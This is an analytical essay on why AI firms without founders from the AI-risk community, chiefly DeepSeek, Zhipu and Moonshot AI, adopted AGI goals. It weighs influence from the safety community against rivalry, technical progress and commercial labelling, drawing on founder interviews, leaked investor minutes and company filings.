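# Firms that adopted AGI and superintelligence goals without founders from the AI-risk community

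## What the question is and what would answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have made it their stated goal. The founders of all three had encountered the fear that such a system could be catastrophic, and many of them shared it. Other companies without such founders later declared the same goal, or the further goal of superintelligence. The best known include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta and Microsoft in the United States.

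Knowing why these firms later adopted the goal would help show how much the early warnings about AI contributed to the race to build it. If companies adopt the goal on their own once the technology looks promising, the people who gave the warnings mattered less to the race than is often supposed. If the companies copied OpenAI, the warners' influence is harder to judge, because OpenAI got its goal partly from them.

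### AGI, superintelligence and the safety community

The definition of AGI above comes from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey of 51 experts by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), who concede that it is vague and that no definition is generally accepted. They trace the term to an article by Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, and its popularity to a book edited by Goertzel and Pennachin. The term was therefore in use before DeepMind or OpenAI existed, and a founder could have picked it up from the research literature without encountering the fear of AGI that often accompanied it.

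OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Schuett and colleagues note that the company has also used a looser definition, AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A loose definition makes AGI easier to adopt as a stated goal. A company that uses the term for a very capable office assistant has promised much less than one that uses it for a machine able to do most jobs.

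Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is usually defined, following the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intelligence that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*). Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that such a system might destroy humanity. By 2025 the word had spread widely enough that Meta used it in the name of its AI division.

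The safety community consists of the researchers, writers, funders and organisations who believe advanced AI could cause catastrophe and work to prevent it. Its members include Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first to take the danger of superintelligent AI seriously. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where money and effort do the most good. According to *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, the community debated its ideas on online forums and got much of its money from Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Funding for AI safety research passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

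### Why the best-known laboratories cannot settle it

DeepMind's founders moved in these circles before they started the company. On Halloween 2009 Shane Legg, soon to be a co-founder, spoke in London on "Machine Super Intelligence" to an audience of 50. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, wrote up the talk under the heading "friendly AI", then a common name for work on safe AI. The following year Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at a singularity conference in San Francisco and secured $2 million from him, as Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent donor to AI safety, invested later and on a small scale. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded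 by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said that he had not backed the first round and that his fund's eventual stake was about 1%.

The link is even clearer at OpenAI. Before the company was founded, Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The Spectator reports that he later credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they took the possibility of catastrophe more seriously than Altman did. One of them, Daniela Amodei, was by then married to Holden Karnofsky, who had helped create Open Philanthropy.

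In all three companies, then, the ambition to build AGI and the fear of it began together. Hassabis's case is a little less clear, since Mallaby says he was obsessed with AI in his teens, long before any conference. He may well have tried to build AGI regardless of what Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote. But his first money came through people who took the singularity seriously, and we can't know what would have happened in 2010 without them.

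Two younger companies are weaker evidence than they first appear, because Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever had both supported work on AI safety before starting them. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The *Superintelligence FAQ* records that Musk had called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and given $10 million to study the danger. Mallaby traces Musk's interest to a conversation with Hassabis. Musk described Mars as a refuge if anything went wrong on Earth, Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him, and Musk then said that he wanted to do AI too. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *What Is AI Superintelligence?*, Sutskever had set up a team for safe superintelligence inside OpenAI before he left to pursue the same aim.

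### Four explanations

**Direct exposure.** On this account, a firm's decision-makers took the goal from the safety community's people or texts. Musk's reaction to Hassabis shows how a warning can spread an ambition, since someone told that a technology could decide the fate of the species can conclude that it is worth controlling. If this explanation holds for a firm, the goal should follow soon after the contact and could predate ChatGPT by years. The firm's stated reasons should include catastrophe, control, or the need for a responsible builder to get there first. It should hire safety researchers early, and some should approach the firm themselves, since the community encouraged members on its forums to work at the major laboratories. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence on its own, because Hao describes how terms such as "AI timeline" and "takeoff" spread through the industry as the community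 grew, so an executive could use them without knowing where they came from.

**Rivalry.** A firm may instead have adopted the goal because OpenAI or another competitor had it and was succeeding. If so, the firm would have declared the goal after a rival's visible success, above all the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its stated reasons would concern falling behind, whether in a market or between countries, and it would recruit from the rival's staff. But competition can change a company's pace without changing its aim. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind was relaxed about OpenAI until ChatGPT appeared; Hassabis then said "this is war", and Google merged its two AI laboratories. DeepMind had been pursuing AGI since 2010, so a rush of spending in 2023 does not show that a firm acquired its goal that year. Copying OpenAI also exposes a firm indirectly to the ideas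 behind OpenAI, and whether that counts as dependence on the safety community is a separate question.

**Capability.** Technical results may have persuaded a firm that AGI was reachable. The obvious candidate is GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. A firm that responded to the research should have adopted the goal between 2020 and late 2022, before there was a commercial success to imitate. It should cite technical results and scaling, the tendency of models to improve predictably with more computing power and data, as its reasons. It should also hire people who can train large models, wherever they worked before.

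Even specialists found these results hard to interpret. DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. Hao reports that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 made the risks seem more urgent and helped draw people and money into AI safety. A founder who became interested in AGI in 2021 could therefore have been responding to the model, to the alarm about it, or to both. ChatGPT raises a similar difficulty because it was a technical demonstration and a commercial success at once.

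**Older beliefs or commercial labelling.** The remaining possibility is that the goal came from older beliefs or is only a label. Some people wanted thinking machines long before there was a safety community. Mallaby attributes Google's interest in DeepMind partly to Larry Page's father having worked on early AI as an academic. If the goal came from an old belief, there should be evidence of it from before GPT-3, the reasons given should concern curiosity or human progress, and hiring should follow the founder's long-standing interests. If it is only a label, it should appear when the word is fashionable, in speeches to customers and investors, and the firm should go on hiring much the same people for much the same products. Labelling is related to rivalry, since the word appeals to customers and investors only after somebody has made it attractive.

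These explanations can be true at the same time. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, shows both fear of the technology and rivalry with Google. Later adopters may have had equally mixed motives. The task is to find out which motive was necessary for a firm to keep its goal.

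### Four marks for judging each firm

Four kinds of evidence help to tell the explanations apart: when the firm first stated the goal, what reason it gave, what it sacrificed to pursue the goal, and what contact it is known to have had with the safety community.

The date of a firm's declaration comes first because talking about AGI became much less risky. "It’s impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," Altman said, as Fortune (2025) reports, and he recalled the pursuit as "cancelable", something that could ruin a career. A founder who declared the goal in those years risked his reputation. By the spring of 2023, Schuett and colleagues wrote that a fringe subject had entered public debate and politics, and declaring the goal after that carried almost no risk. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a convenient dividing line. ChatGPT can't have caused an earlier statement,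 though rivalry over earlier models could have. A later statement is compatible with every explanation, and it gives only the latest possible date of adoption, because a firm may hold a goal privately before announcing it.

A firm counts only if it has stated the goal, and training large models is not enough. Schuett and colleagues, who ran their survey in April and May 2023, defined "AGI labs" as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then added Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. This wording implies that they did not think either company had clearly declared the goal by then.

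A stated reason is most useful as evidence when it dates from the decision itself, because companies revise their histories, sometimes under pressure. During its legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI published an account of its founding, saying that a nonprofit had seemed the right path at the time and that it later realised the structure would have to change to attract capital. That may be true, but it is also what a company in that position would want to say. The emails from 2015 are better evidence of what the founders thought then.

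Costly commitments are spending, hiring or forgone revenue that a firm would not accept if the goal were only a label. A fair standard of comparison is Google's support for DeepMind, which Mallaby puts at nearly a billion dollars a year for research in London. The size of the spending alone can mislead, because a cloud company earns money from its data centres whether or not AGI arrives. A vast building programme may show only that the company expects demand for computing. Research spending with no product in view is stronger evidence that a firm is committed to the goal, as is forgone revenue.

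Contact with the safety community can explain a firm's adoption of these goals only if it came first and involved the community's ideas. Mark Zuckerberg had Hassabis to dinner when DeepMind was looking for a buyer, and told him that AI would be central to Facebook. Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3-D printing, found him just as enthusiastic about those, and sold to Google. Zuckerberg had therefore met an AI-risk founder, but Mallaby's account of the dinner gives no sign that they discussed the risk. Later hires are ambiguous too. Microsoft could have hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs its AI work, because it was interested in his ideas about AI or simply because it wanted a rival's talent.

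### What silence can and cannot show

The last mark is the weakest part of this method. A documented meeting or a quotation from Bostrom is evidence of contact. The absence of any such record is evidence against contact only to the extent that contact would have left one, which depends on how much a founder says in public.

When a founder rarely speaks publicly, finding no mention of AI-risk reading is only weak evidence that he hadn't done any. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a founder had or had not read about AI risk. If he gives long interviews every month, there might be an 80% chance that such reading would have come up somewhere, so finding nothing lowers the probability that he had done it from 50% to about 17%. If he rarely speaks, the chance that it would have come up might be only 10%, and finding nothing lowers the probability to about 47%. These figures are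 illustrative, but the second case is close to that of DeepSeek, which has a public mission statement about AGI and a founder who seldom gives interviews.

Even well-documented companies keep much of their reasoning private. Altman's 2015 email about Google became public years later, after Musk and OpenAI went to court. Most later adopters have not had their early correspondence released through a comparable lawsuit.

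Distance and language add to the problem. Mallaby spent eight days in China in March 2026 meeting AI researchers and company staff, and found that they "actually do care about AI safety", which he had not expected. His publisher arranged the meetings, and his impression does not show when they began to care or what they had read. But it shows how easily a well-informed outsider can mistake his own lack of information for other people's lack of interest. For a secretive founder, the evidence therefore supports only "no known contact", which is far from showing that he reached the goal alone.

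## DeepSeek: a hedge fund that set out to build AGI

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. AGI has been its stated goal since its founding in 2023, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is not known to have had contact with the safety community before then. Most of what outsiders know about his reasons comes from two interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves, in May 2023 and July 2024, and the unofficial minutes of a 2026 investor meeting. He had otherwise stayed mostly out of the public eye, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile from January 2025.

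### From camera tracking to 10,000 GPUs

Liang took two engineering degrees at Zhejiang University, finishing in 2010 with a thesis on tracking objects with a cheap movable camera, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liang Wenfeng*. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the first of the Waves interviews, Yu (2023) writes that by 2008 Liang was already convinced AI would change the world, when few people agreed. That may be true, but Yu was profiling a founder who had just announced an AI company, and writers of such profiles tend to find early signs. The thesis shows that Liang worked on AI before it was fashionable, though on a narrow problem, in the same year that Hassabis and Legg started DeepMind.

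After graduating, Liang lived in a cheap rented house in Chengdu and tried to apply AI in one field after another until he succeeded in finance. High-Flyer was founded in 2015. By 2021 it managed 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), making it one of China's four leading quantitative funds.

Its spending on computing is the best evidence from before ChatGPT, because the purchases have dates. Liang told Yu that the firm started with a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip companies use to train AI models, and had 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019. It set up an AI company in 2019 and built a supercomputer, Firefly I, with 1,100 GPUs for about 200 million yuan. Two years later it put 1 billion yuan, roughly $150 million, into Firefly II, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Many in the industry considered that the minimum for training a large model from scratch. Yu reports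 that even in 2023, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs.

Liang said that quantitative investing alone would need only a few cards. He attributed the purchase to curiosity and compared it to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. But he also wanted to know whether a single paradigm could describe the whole financial market and whether it would apply more broadly, and a fund that found one would have made a great deal of money from it.

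High-Flyer also risked less than the full price of the purchase. Liang said that old Nvidia cards resold well, so the fund could have recovered part of its money if the research had led nowhere. He also said that electricity and maintenance came to only about 1% of the hardware cost each year. Firefly II is therefore evidence that High-Flyer was seriously interested in large-scale AI by 2021, but not that anyone at the fund had AGI in mind.

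### Curiosity, language and GPT-3

On 11 April 2023, a little over four months after the release of ChatGPT, High-Flyer announced that it would build large models. In May it named the new company DeepSeek and said, in Yu's paraphrase, that it would work on "real human-level artificial intelligence", which is close to the usual definition of AGI.

Yu asked Liang whether he meant to train a general model or one for finance. Liang answered that DeepSeek was going to build AGI. He explained that many of High-Flyer's first employees had worked on AI and that AGI was one of the hardest things they could try next, so their question was how to do it rather than why.

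When Yu pressed him on why a company would do research without a product in view, he said that he was curious and wanted to test a conjecture. He suggested that human thinking may be a language process, in which people believe they are thinking when they are really weaving language in their heads. If so, a machine that masters language could come close to human thought, and large language models are the place to look for AGI. He was most excited to find out whether the conjecture was true.

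This reason is scientific and depends on technical results. No language model in 2010 could hold a conversation, so a founder with the same conjecture would have had nothing to test it on. The conjecture became worth a large investment only once models such as GPT-3 wrote fluently.

Liang said that insiders saw AlexNet as the great event in AI, while outsiders saw ChatGPT that way. AlexNet was a neural network that in 2012 recognised images with far fewer errors than other models and revived a dormant field. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, he said, "the direction was clear", and progress would need a lot of computing power. High-Flyer began investing in Firefly II the following year, when he recalled that most people still couldn't understand why.

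The dates fit the capability explanation well, since the big purchase came within about a year after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT's release. But Liang was looking back from May 2023, when buying GPUs early had come to look far-sighted. He says the need for computing power became clear in 2020, but not that he decided on AGI then. He could have settled on that goal at any point in the roughly two years between Firefly II and the first public statement of it, or earlier.

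Liang added a national reason in July 2024, after DeepSeek's V2 model had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. In his second interview with Yu, also translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he argued that China had spent thirty years using other countries' inventions and should start contributing its own. He said people often described Chinese AI as one or two years behind, but the real gap was between originality and imitation. This is a form of rivalry, though more between countries than between firms. Liang did not make this argument in the 2023 interview. He may have come to it as the company succeeded, or Yu may have drawn it out by asking why Chinese firms prefer applications to research.

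The goal did affect what DeepSeek worked on. Liang estimated that even the best Chinese companies needed four times as much computing power as the international leaders to get the same result, twice as much because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. He told Yu that a company that only wanted to sell applications could reasonably copy the design of Llama, Meta's open model, but "our destination is AGI", and with few chips that meant inventing more efficient designs. One of DeepSeek's inventions changed the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, and cut its memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. V2 could then run for about one-seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Efficiency is also good business, so this doesn't prove that the goal was sincere. But most attempts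 to redesign the attention mechanism had failed, so this was a slow and risky approach if AGI was only a slogan.

### How much ChatGPT mattered

Some evidence points to rivalry with OpenAI. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek started hiring at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. One of its early aims was to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Liang also brought up OpenAI repeatedly. In 2023 he said that it had burned a lot of money before its breakthrough, and that its first investors had not been thinking about returns. In 2024 he said that "OpenAI is not a god" and couldn't always stay in front.

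Replication is weaker evidence of rivalry than it seems. Anyone who wants to understand the best language model has good reason to reproduce it first, and Liang said that GPT-4 still held many mysteries. He also told Yu that copying a model from published papers and code was cheap, while research required all kinds of experiments and comparisons and cost much more, but he chose research anyway. His remarks about OpenAI's investors come closer to imitation, because he cited OpenAI as proof that a company could spend heavily on research without a commercial plan and still succeed. OpenAI's example may have made AGI look like a sensible goal for a firm.

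In other ways DeepSeek seemed unworried about falling behind. It put off making consumer products, and Liang said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the research if he had to, because it wasn't profitable. When Yu suggested hiring from OpenAI or its competitors, Liang replied that experience mattered little in the long run and that China had plenty of suitable candidates. His core technical staff were mostly new graduates or one or two years out of university, and he said nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas.

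Most plausibly, ChatGPT determined when Liang started a company for large models, and perhaps also led him to call its purpose AGI. High-Flyer already had 10,000 A100s, a staff keen to use them and the example of GPT-3, so it would probably have trained language models sooner or later without ChatGPT. It is much less certain that it would have announced AGI as its goal. GPT-3, the technical result that impressed Liang, also came from a company with AI-risk founders, OpenAI.

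### Who paid for the research

High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work. Liang talked to venture capitalists in 2023 and found that they wanted products quickly and a way to sell their stake, which did not suit a company that put research first. He said that, if necessary, he could redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan that High-Flyer gave to charity each year. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, investors including Tencent and Alibaba approached him, and he put them off. GZERO Media, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he was reluctant to take money that might change the company's practice of giving its models away.

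In 2026 Liang changed his mind. DeepSeek's first outside round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, according to a Chinese report translated by Sinocism (2026). Liang put in 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a state AI fund 1 billion. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* notes that the round came amid growing pressure from ByteDance and start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Competition therefore probably did change how DeepSeek funded its work, three years after it chose its goal.

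Liang himself contributed nearly $3 billion, more than a sixth of his estimated fortune before the round. Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth still rose from $16.7 billion to $36 billion when the new investors valued the company, Fortune (2026) reports.

### The investor meeting of 2026

In late July 2026, a purported transcript of Liang's meeting with these investors spread across the Chinese internet. Li and Wen obtained a copy for China's National Business Daily. In their report, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026), an institution that had invested in DeepSeek said that the transcript was genuine and that the meeting took place in May. DeepSeek did not answer their questions, and Bloomberg could not verify the text. The company had still not officially confirmed it in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

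According to Fortune, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Liang suspended the next round of fundraising, partly out of frustration at online reports of what he had said. This suggests the leaked transcript is real in substance, although he could have been just as angry about distortions. Because the transcript is unofficial and unconfirmed, its exact wording deserves little weight.

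In the version on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, Liang opens by telling the investors that he and his first few dozen colleagues acted out of goodwill towards the world and thought the work would be useful to humanity, and that they had not set out to make money. He presents AGI as the company's only line of work. DeepSeek won't make video or 3D generators, because he thinks they have little to do with intelligence, and he regards its consumer and business products as by-products.

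Liang describes progress towards AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, and the step for 2026 is agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Continual learning comes next. In *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), by the Chinese outlet elsewhere, Liang says AI can't yet replace an employee because today's models stop learning when their training ends, so people have to supply all the context for every new task. After continual learning, he expects models that can do nearly everything people can, including developing their own successors. The last step is robots that do housework and look after old people.

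He also describes giving up revenue. In Li and Wen's account, he tells the investors that demand hardly responds to price at current levels, so DeepSeek could charge 50% more, or even double, and customers would use almost as much. Instead, it sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. Liang also has a business argument for this, which is that other companies can't profitably compete by running DeepSeek's free models at that price. And because his listeners had an interest in the company's future value, it suited him to tell them that the opportunities so far were sesame seeds and that a watermelon lay ahead.

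*梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), by 机构调研记, a Chinese finance account, reports that Liang hopes to cut the American lead to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the computing power. He compares his position with that of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and says DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent the entire 50 billion yuan. Rivalry is more evident in these remarks than in the earlier interviews, but by 2026 Liang had already been pursuing AGI for at least three years.

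### Does "AI to help us build AGI" come from an older idea?

In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek needs "AI to help us build AGI", and he uses the word "singularity" for the point at which models develop their own successors. The British mathematician I. J. Good described a similar idea in 1965, when he argued that a machine able to design better machines would bring about an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and Bostrom later made this process, known as recursive self-improvement, central to their warnings. If Liang took the idea from that tradition, DeepSeek's plan would be based partly on the safety community's texts.

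Liang's explanation of the plan is more practical. In the translation by Momentum Works, which publishes on Asia's digital economy, an investor mentions that people abroad speak of recursive improvement, and Liang responds by talking about productivity. He says the next model should first be useful to DeepSeek's own staff, so that they can build the one after it faster. He calls building general intelligence by hand "tiring and bitter" and says half of the company's core researchers are busy labelling data. A manager in that position could want a machine to take over some of the work without having read Good.

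Liang's idea also differs in content from the older one, since Good and Yudkowsky imagined a much more sudden change. He denies that AGI will arrive at a critical point, although he expects progress to become non-linear as AI speeds up research. The outlet elsewhere reports him describing a "gradual" singularity. His 2024 interview suggests that he may have drawn the idea from machine-learning practice, without needing a theory of an intelligence explosion. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go, because in all three a system can check its own answers and might reach a high level of intelligence by teaching itself.

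The plan probably came from engineering, and the word "singularity" from the general culture of the AI industry. Even if DeepSeek clearly borrowed either one, that would reveal little about its origins, because the company was already three years old by the time of the meeting.

### What DeepSeek's people have said about danger

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. This would ordinarily mean little, because people rarely bring up catastrophe with investors. But Liang spent part of the meeting describing models that would build their own successors, the process that most worries the safety community. A founder who had absorbed that community's literature might have been expected to mention control. His silence is therefore moderate evidence that he was not thinking about the danger, and weaker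 evidence that he had never read about it.

DeepSeek's mission statement is similar. In its introduction to the 2024 interview, ChinaTalk noted that the statement did not mention safety, competition or the stakes for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". This is evidence against rivalry as a motive, as well as against exposure to the AI-risk community's ideas, although few companies would say in a mission statement that they want to catch up with OpenAI.

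Liang's policy on openness also fits poorly with a fear of catastrophe. He told Yu in 2024 that DeepSeek would not go closed-source, and in the leaked minutes he calls open source the company's original intention. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so someone who thought AGI might be catastrophic would have strong reason to hesitate before releasing one. In a 2023 interview, Liang gave a different worry as one reason for sharing the technology: a few people and companies might monopolise it. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry about Google in 2015. Liang may have picked it up from them, but it is also common among programmers who write free software, whom he mentioned with admiration in the same interview.

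In November 2025, however, a speaker for DeepSeek warned about the dangers of AI in a discussion among six Hangzhou technology firms at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* gives his name as Victor Chen. He predicted a honeymoon of three to five years in which AI would make people more productive, before it started to take their jobs. In ten to twenty years, he said, the danger could grow as AI replaced most jobs and shook the social order. He said technology companies should then act as "guardians of humanity" and at least protect human safety.

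Most of this concerns unemployment, which is not the safety community's main fear. Chen came closer to that fear when he said that earlier machines had been tools, while AI could become a subject in society and grow smarter than people. He also thought nobody could really stop or slow AI's development, because some company would always push ahead for profit. He used this to explain why he was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about society. Altman had made much the same claim in his 2015 email to Musk, as a reason to start a laboratory.

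Either man could have reached that view by watching the industry. Chen also spoke two and a half years after DeepSeek had adopted its goal, so even if contact with the safety community influenced his remarks, it may have come too late to explain the goal. Liang had heard of at least one person close to that community by July 2024, because Yu asked him about Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that DeepSeek employed "inscrutable wizards". Liang replied that these employees were mostly recent graduates.

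## Zhipu and Moonshot AI: Chinese start-ups with AGI missions

The founders of Zhipu and Moonshot AI, two Beijing-based rivals of DeepSeek, came from university research and were working on large language models before ChatGPT appeared. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came to AGI from finance. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, professors at Tsinghua University, founded Zhipu in 2019. The company now goes by Z.ai, and its legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology. Yang Zhilin, a Tsinghua graduate born in 1992, started Moonshot in March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

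### When Zhipu took up AGI

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Laboratory, where Tang is a professor, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Knowledge engineering, an older branch of AI, stores facts in a form computers can reason about. In an undated company description reprinted by Caproasia, Zhipu gives its mission as "teaching machines to think like humans". It says it combines large models with "knowledge graphs", databases of facts and the links between them, to build an engine "towards artificial general intelligence".

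Zhipu dates this ambition to its founding. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, the board says that making machines think like humans has been the company's "sole objective" since 2019, and calls the company a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI". *China's AGI Pioneer and Leader Z.ai Listed on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (PR Newswire, 2026), the company's release on its January 2026 listing, makes a similar claim. If this is accurate, Zhipu had its goal a year before GPT-3 and three years before ChatGPT, so neither could have caused it.

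Zhipu made these statements to shareholders in 2026, when a long commitment to AGI had become a selling point, and it quoted nothing from 2019. The mission is also vague enough that its meaning could have changed. A laboratory that specialised in knowledge graphs could have spoken of machines that think like humans and meant software that answers questions well. Zhipu may well have had the slogan from the start and only later come to understand it as AGI.

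Zhipu launched GLM, its framework for training large models, in 2021. In 2022 it released a model with 130 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Tang also led Wu Dao, a series of very large models that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, unveiled in 2021. He was therefore building models like GPT-3 at both organizations within about a year of its release, well before ChatGPT showed that the public wanted them.

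This is what the capability explanation predicts. Rivalry also played a part, since a Chinese project similar in size to OpenAI's GPT-3 was partly an attempt to catch up. But in 2021 the competition was mostly scientific, and there was little commercial success to copy.

### What the goal cost Zhipu

Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue, and 3.2 billion yuan (about $450 million) in 2025, more than four times its revenue. The company raised HK$4.17 billion in its share offering and planned to spend 70% of it on developing models through 2028, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026).

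Most of Zhipu's revenue comes from ordinary business software, and nearly three-quarters of its 2025 revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers. In the annual results, the board gives a formula in which the commercial value of AGI equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens customers use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and customers often pay by the token. Under this formula, AGI is something Zhipu already sells, which is very different from a machine that matches people at most tasks.

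The word is therefore partly a label. But Zhipu, like DeepSeek, could have spent much less by adapting someone else's open model, so its research budget suggests that it means to build much more capable systems, whatever it calls them. It is harder to judge how much its founders sacrificed, because outside investors willingly bore much of the cost. Caixin Global reports that retail investors oversubscribed the offering 1,159 times.

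### Yang Zhilin's faith in scaling

Yang explained his thinking at much greater length in three conversations from 2024, translated in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*. He says he settled on language models in 2017, when they were mainly used to help speech-recognition software choose between possible transcriptions. He argued that language is a projection of the world, so a model that can estimate the probability of any piece of text has learned something about the world, and with a wide enough range of data it could become a general model of it.

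Yang learned to rely on scale as an intern at Google, where in late 2018 he began working on language models based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots. Many researchers were then devising elaborate methods to gain a little accuracy on small datasets, which he calls "detailed woodcarving". Yang concluded that a good method needed only to be general enough to cover every problem and to keep improving with more computing power. He was first author of two widely cited papers on language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet (ChinaTalk, *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*). According to the *Yang Zhilin* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, he then worked on Huawei's PanGu model in 2020 and led a team on Wu Dao at the Beijing Academy in 2021.

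In 2024 Tencent News asked him for the probability that scaling would ultimately fail, and he answered "About 0." He called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years and estimated that it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That November, when many people suspected that larger models no longer brought large gains, he said that scaling would continue through reinforcement learning instead, in which a model improves by trying answers and being rewarded for good ones.

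Yang's other reasons are vaguer. He expects AGI to raise productivity and help civilisation reach its next stage. In AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, he compares AGI to the dark side of the moon, from which the company takes its Chinese name, and says the work is about "exploring the unknown". This resembles Liang's curiosity, but Yang had spent years on the technical problem before founding a company to solve it.

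### What he took from OpenAI

Yang credits OpenAI with finding the one principle that works in AI, which is to train a model to predict the next token and then make it bigger. He recalls that in 2017 and 2018 people in his circle preferred to work at places like Google and regarded OpenAI as "either crazy or a scam". Many who had talked to Sutskever came away thinking he was far too sure of himself. Yang said Moonshot should learn from OpenAI's "techno-idealism" and combine it with the commercial sense of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

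Yang learned to value scale at Google, but he credits OpenAI with betting on it early and proving that it worked, so the influence of the scaling results on him is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's example. His memory of Sutskever also shows that young researchers in his circle were hearing about OpenAI's ambitions years before ChatGPT, even if most of them laughed.

ChatGPT then made the company possible by increasing the supply of money and people. Yang says that on the day it came out he was already looking for a team and trying out ideas. He spent a month or two in the United States around the turn of the year, and one night he calculated that the computing needed to train a model and serve its users would require at least $100 million, raised within months. He told few people, because nobody would have believed it was possible. Looking back, he thought he had about a month to begin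 raising money, because investors had not yet reacted in January 2023 and by April he would have been too late.

Yang raised nearly 2 billion yuan that year. In February 2024, according to Tencent News, Moonshot raised more than $1 billion in a round led by Alibaba. Yang was responding to commercial demand as well as technical progress. In a 2025 remark collected by Tech Buzz China and AI Proem (2026), he said AI had never had such a breakthrough in 70 years and called the arrival of 100 million users "a clear signal".

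Some of Yang's talk of AGI may have been meant for investors. When an interviewer asked whether companies like his should tell a story about AGI or about a hugely popular app, he said it depended on the investors' mindset, but that for Moonshot both were ends in themselves. He argued that user data would eventually improve models more than size would, so a company that neglected its users might never reach AGI. This view is technically plausible, but it also suited Moonshot's interest in promoting its app.

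His career is better evidence of sincerity than Moonshot's spending, which outsiders can't yet examine as they can Zhipu's. Moonshot has raised more than $5.5 billion, but it filed for its Hong Kong listing confidentially, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* reported in September 2026.

### How safety ideas reached Chinese laboratories

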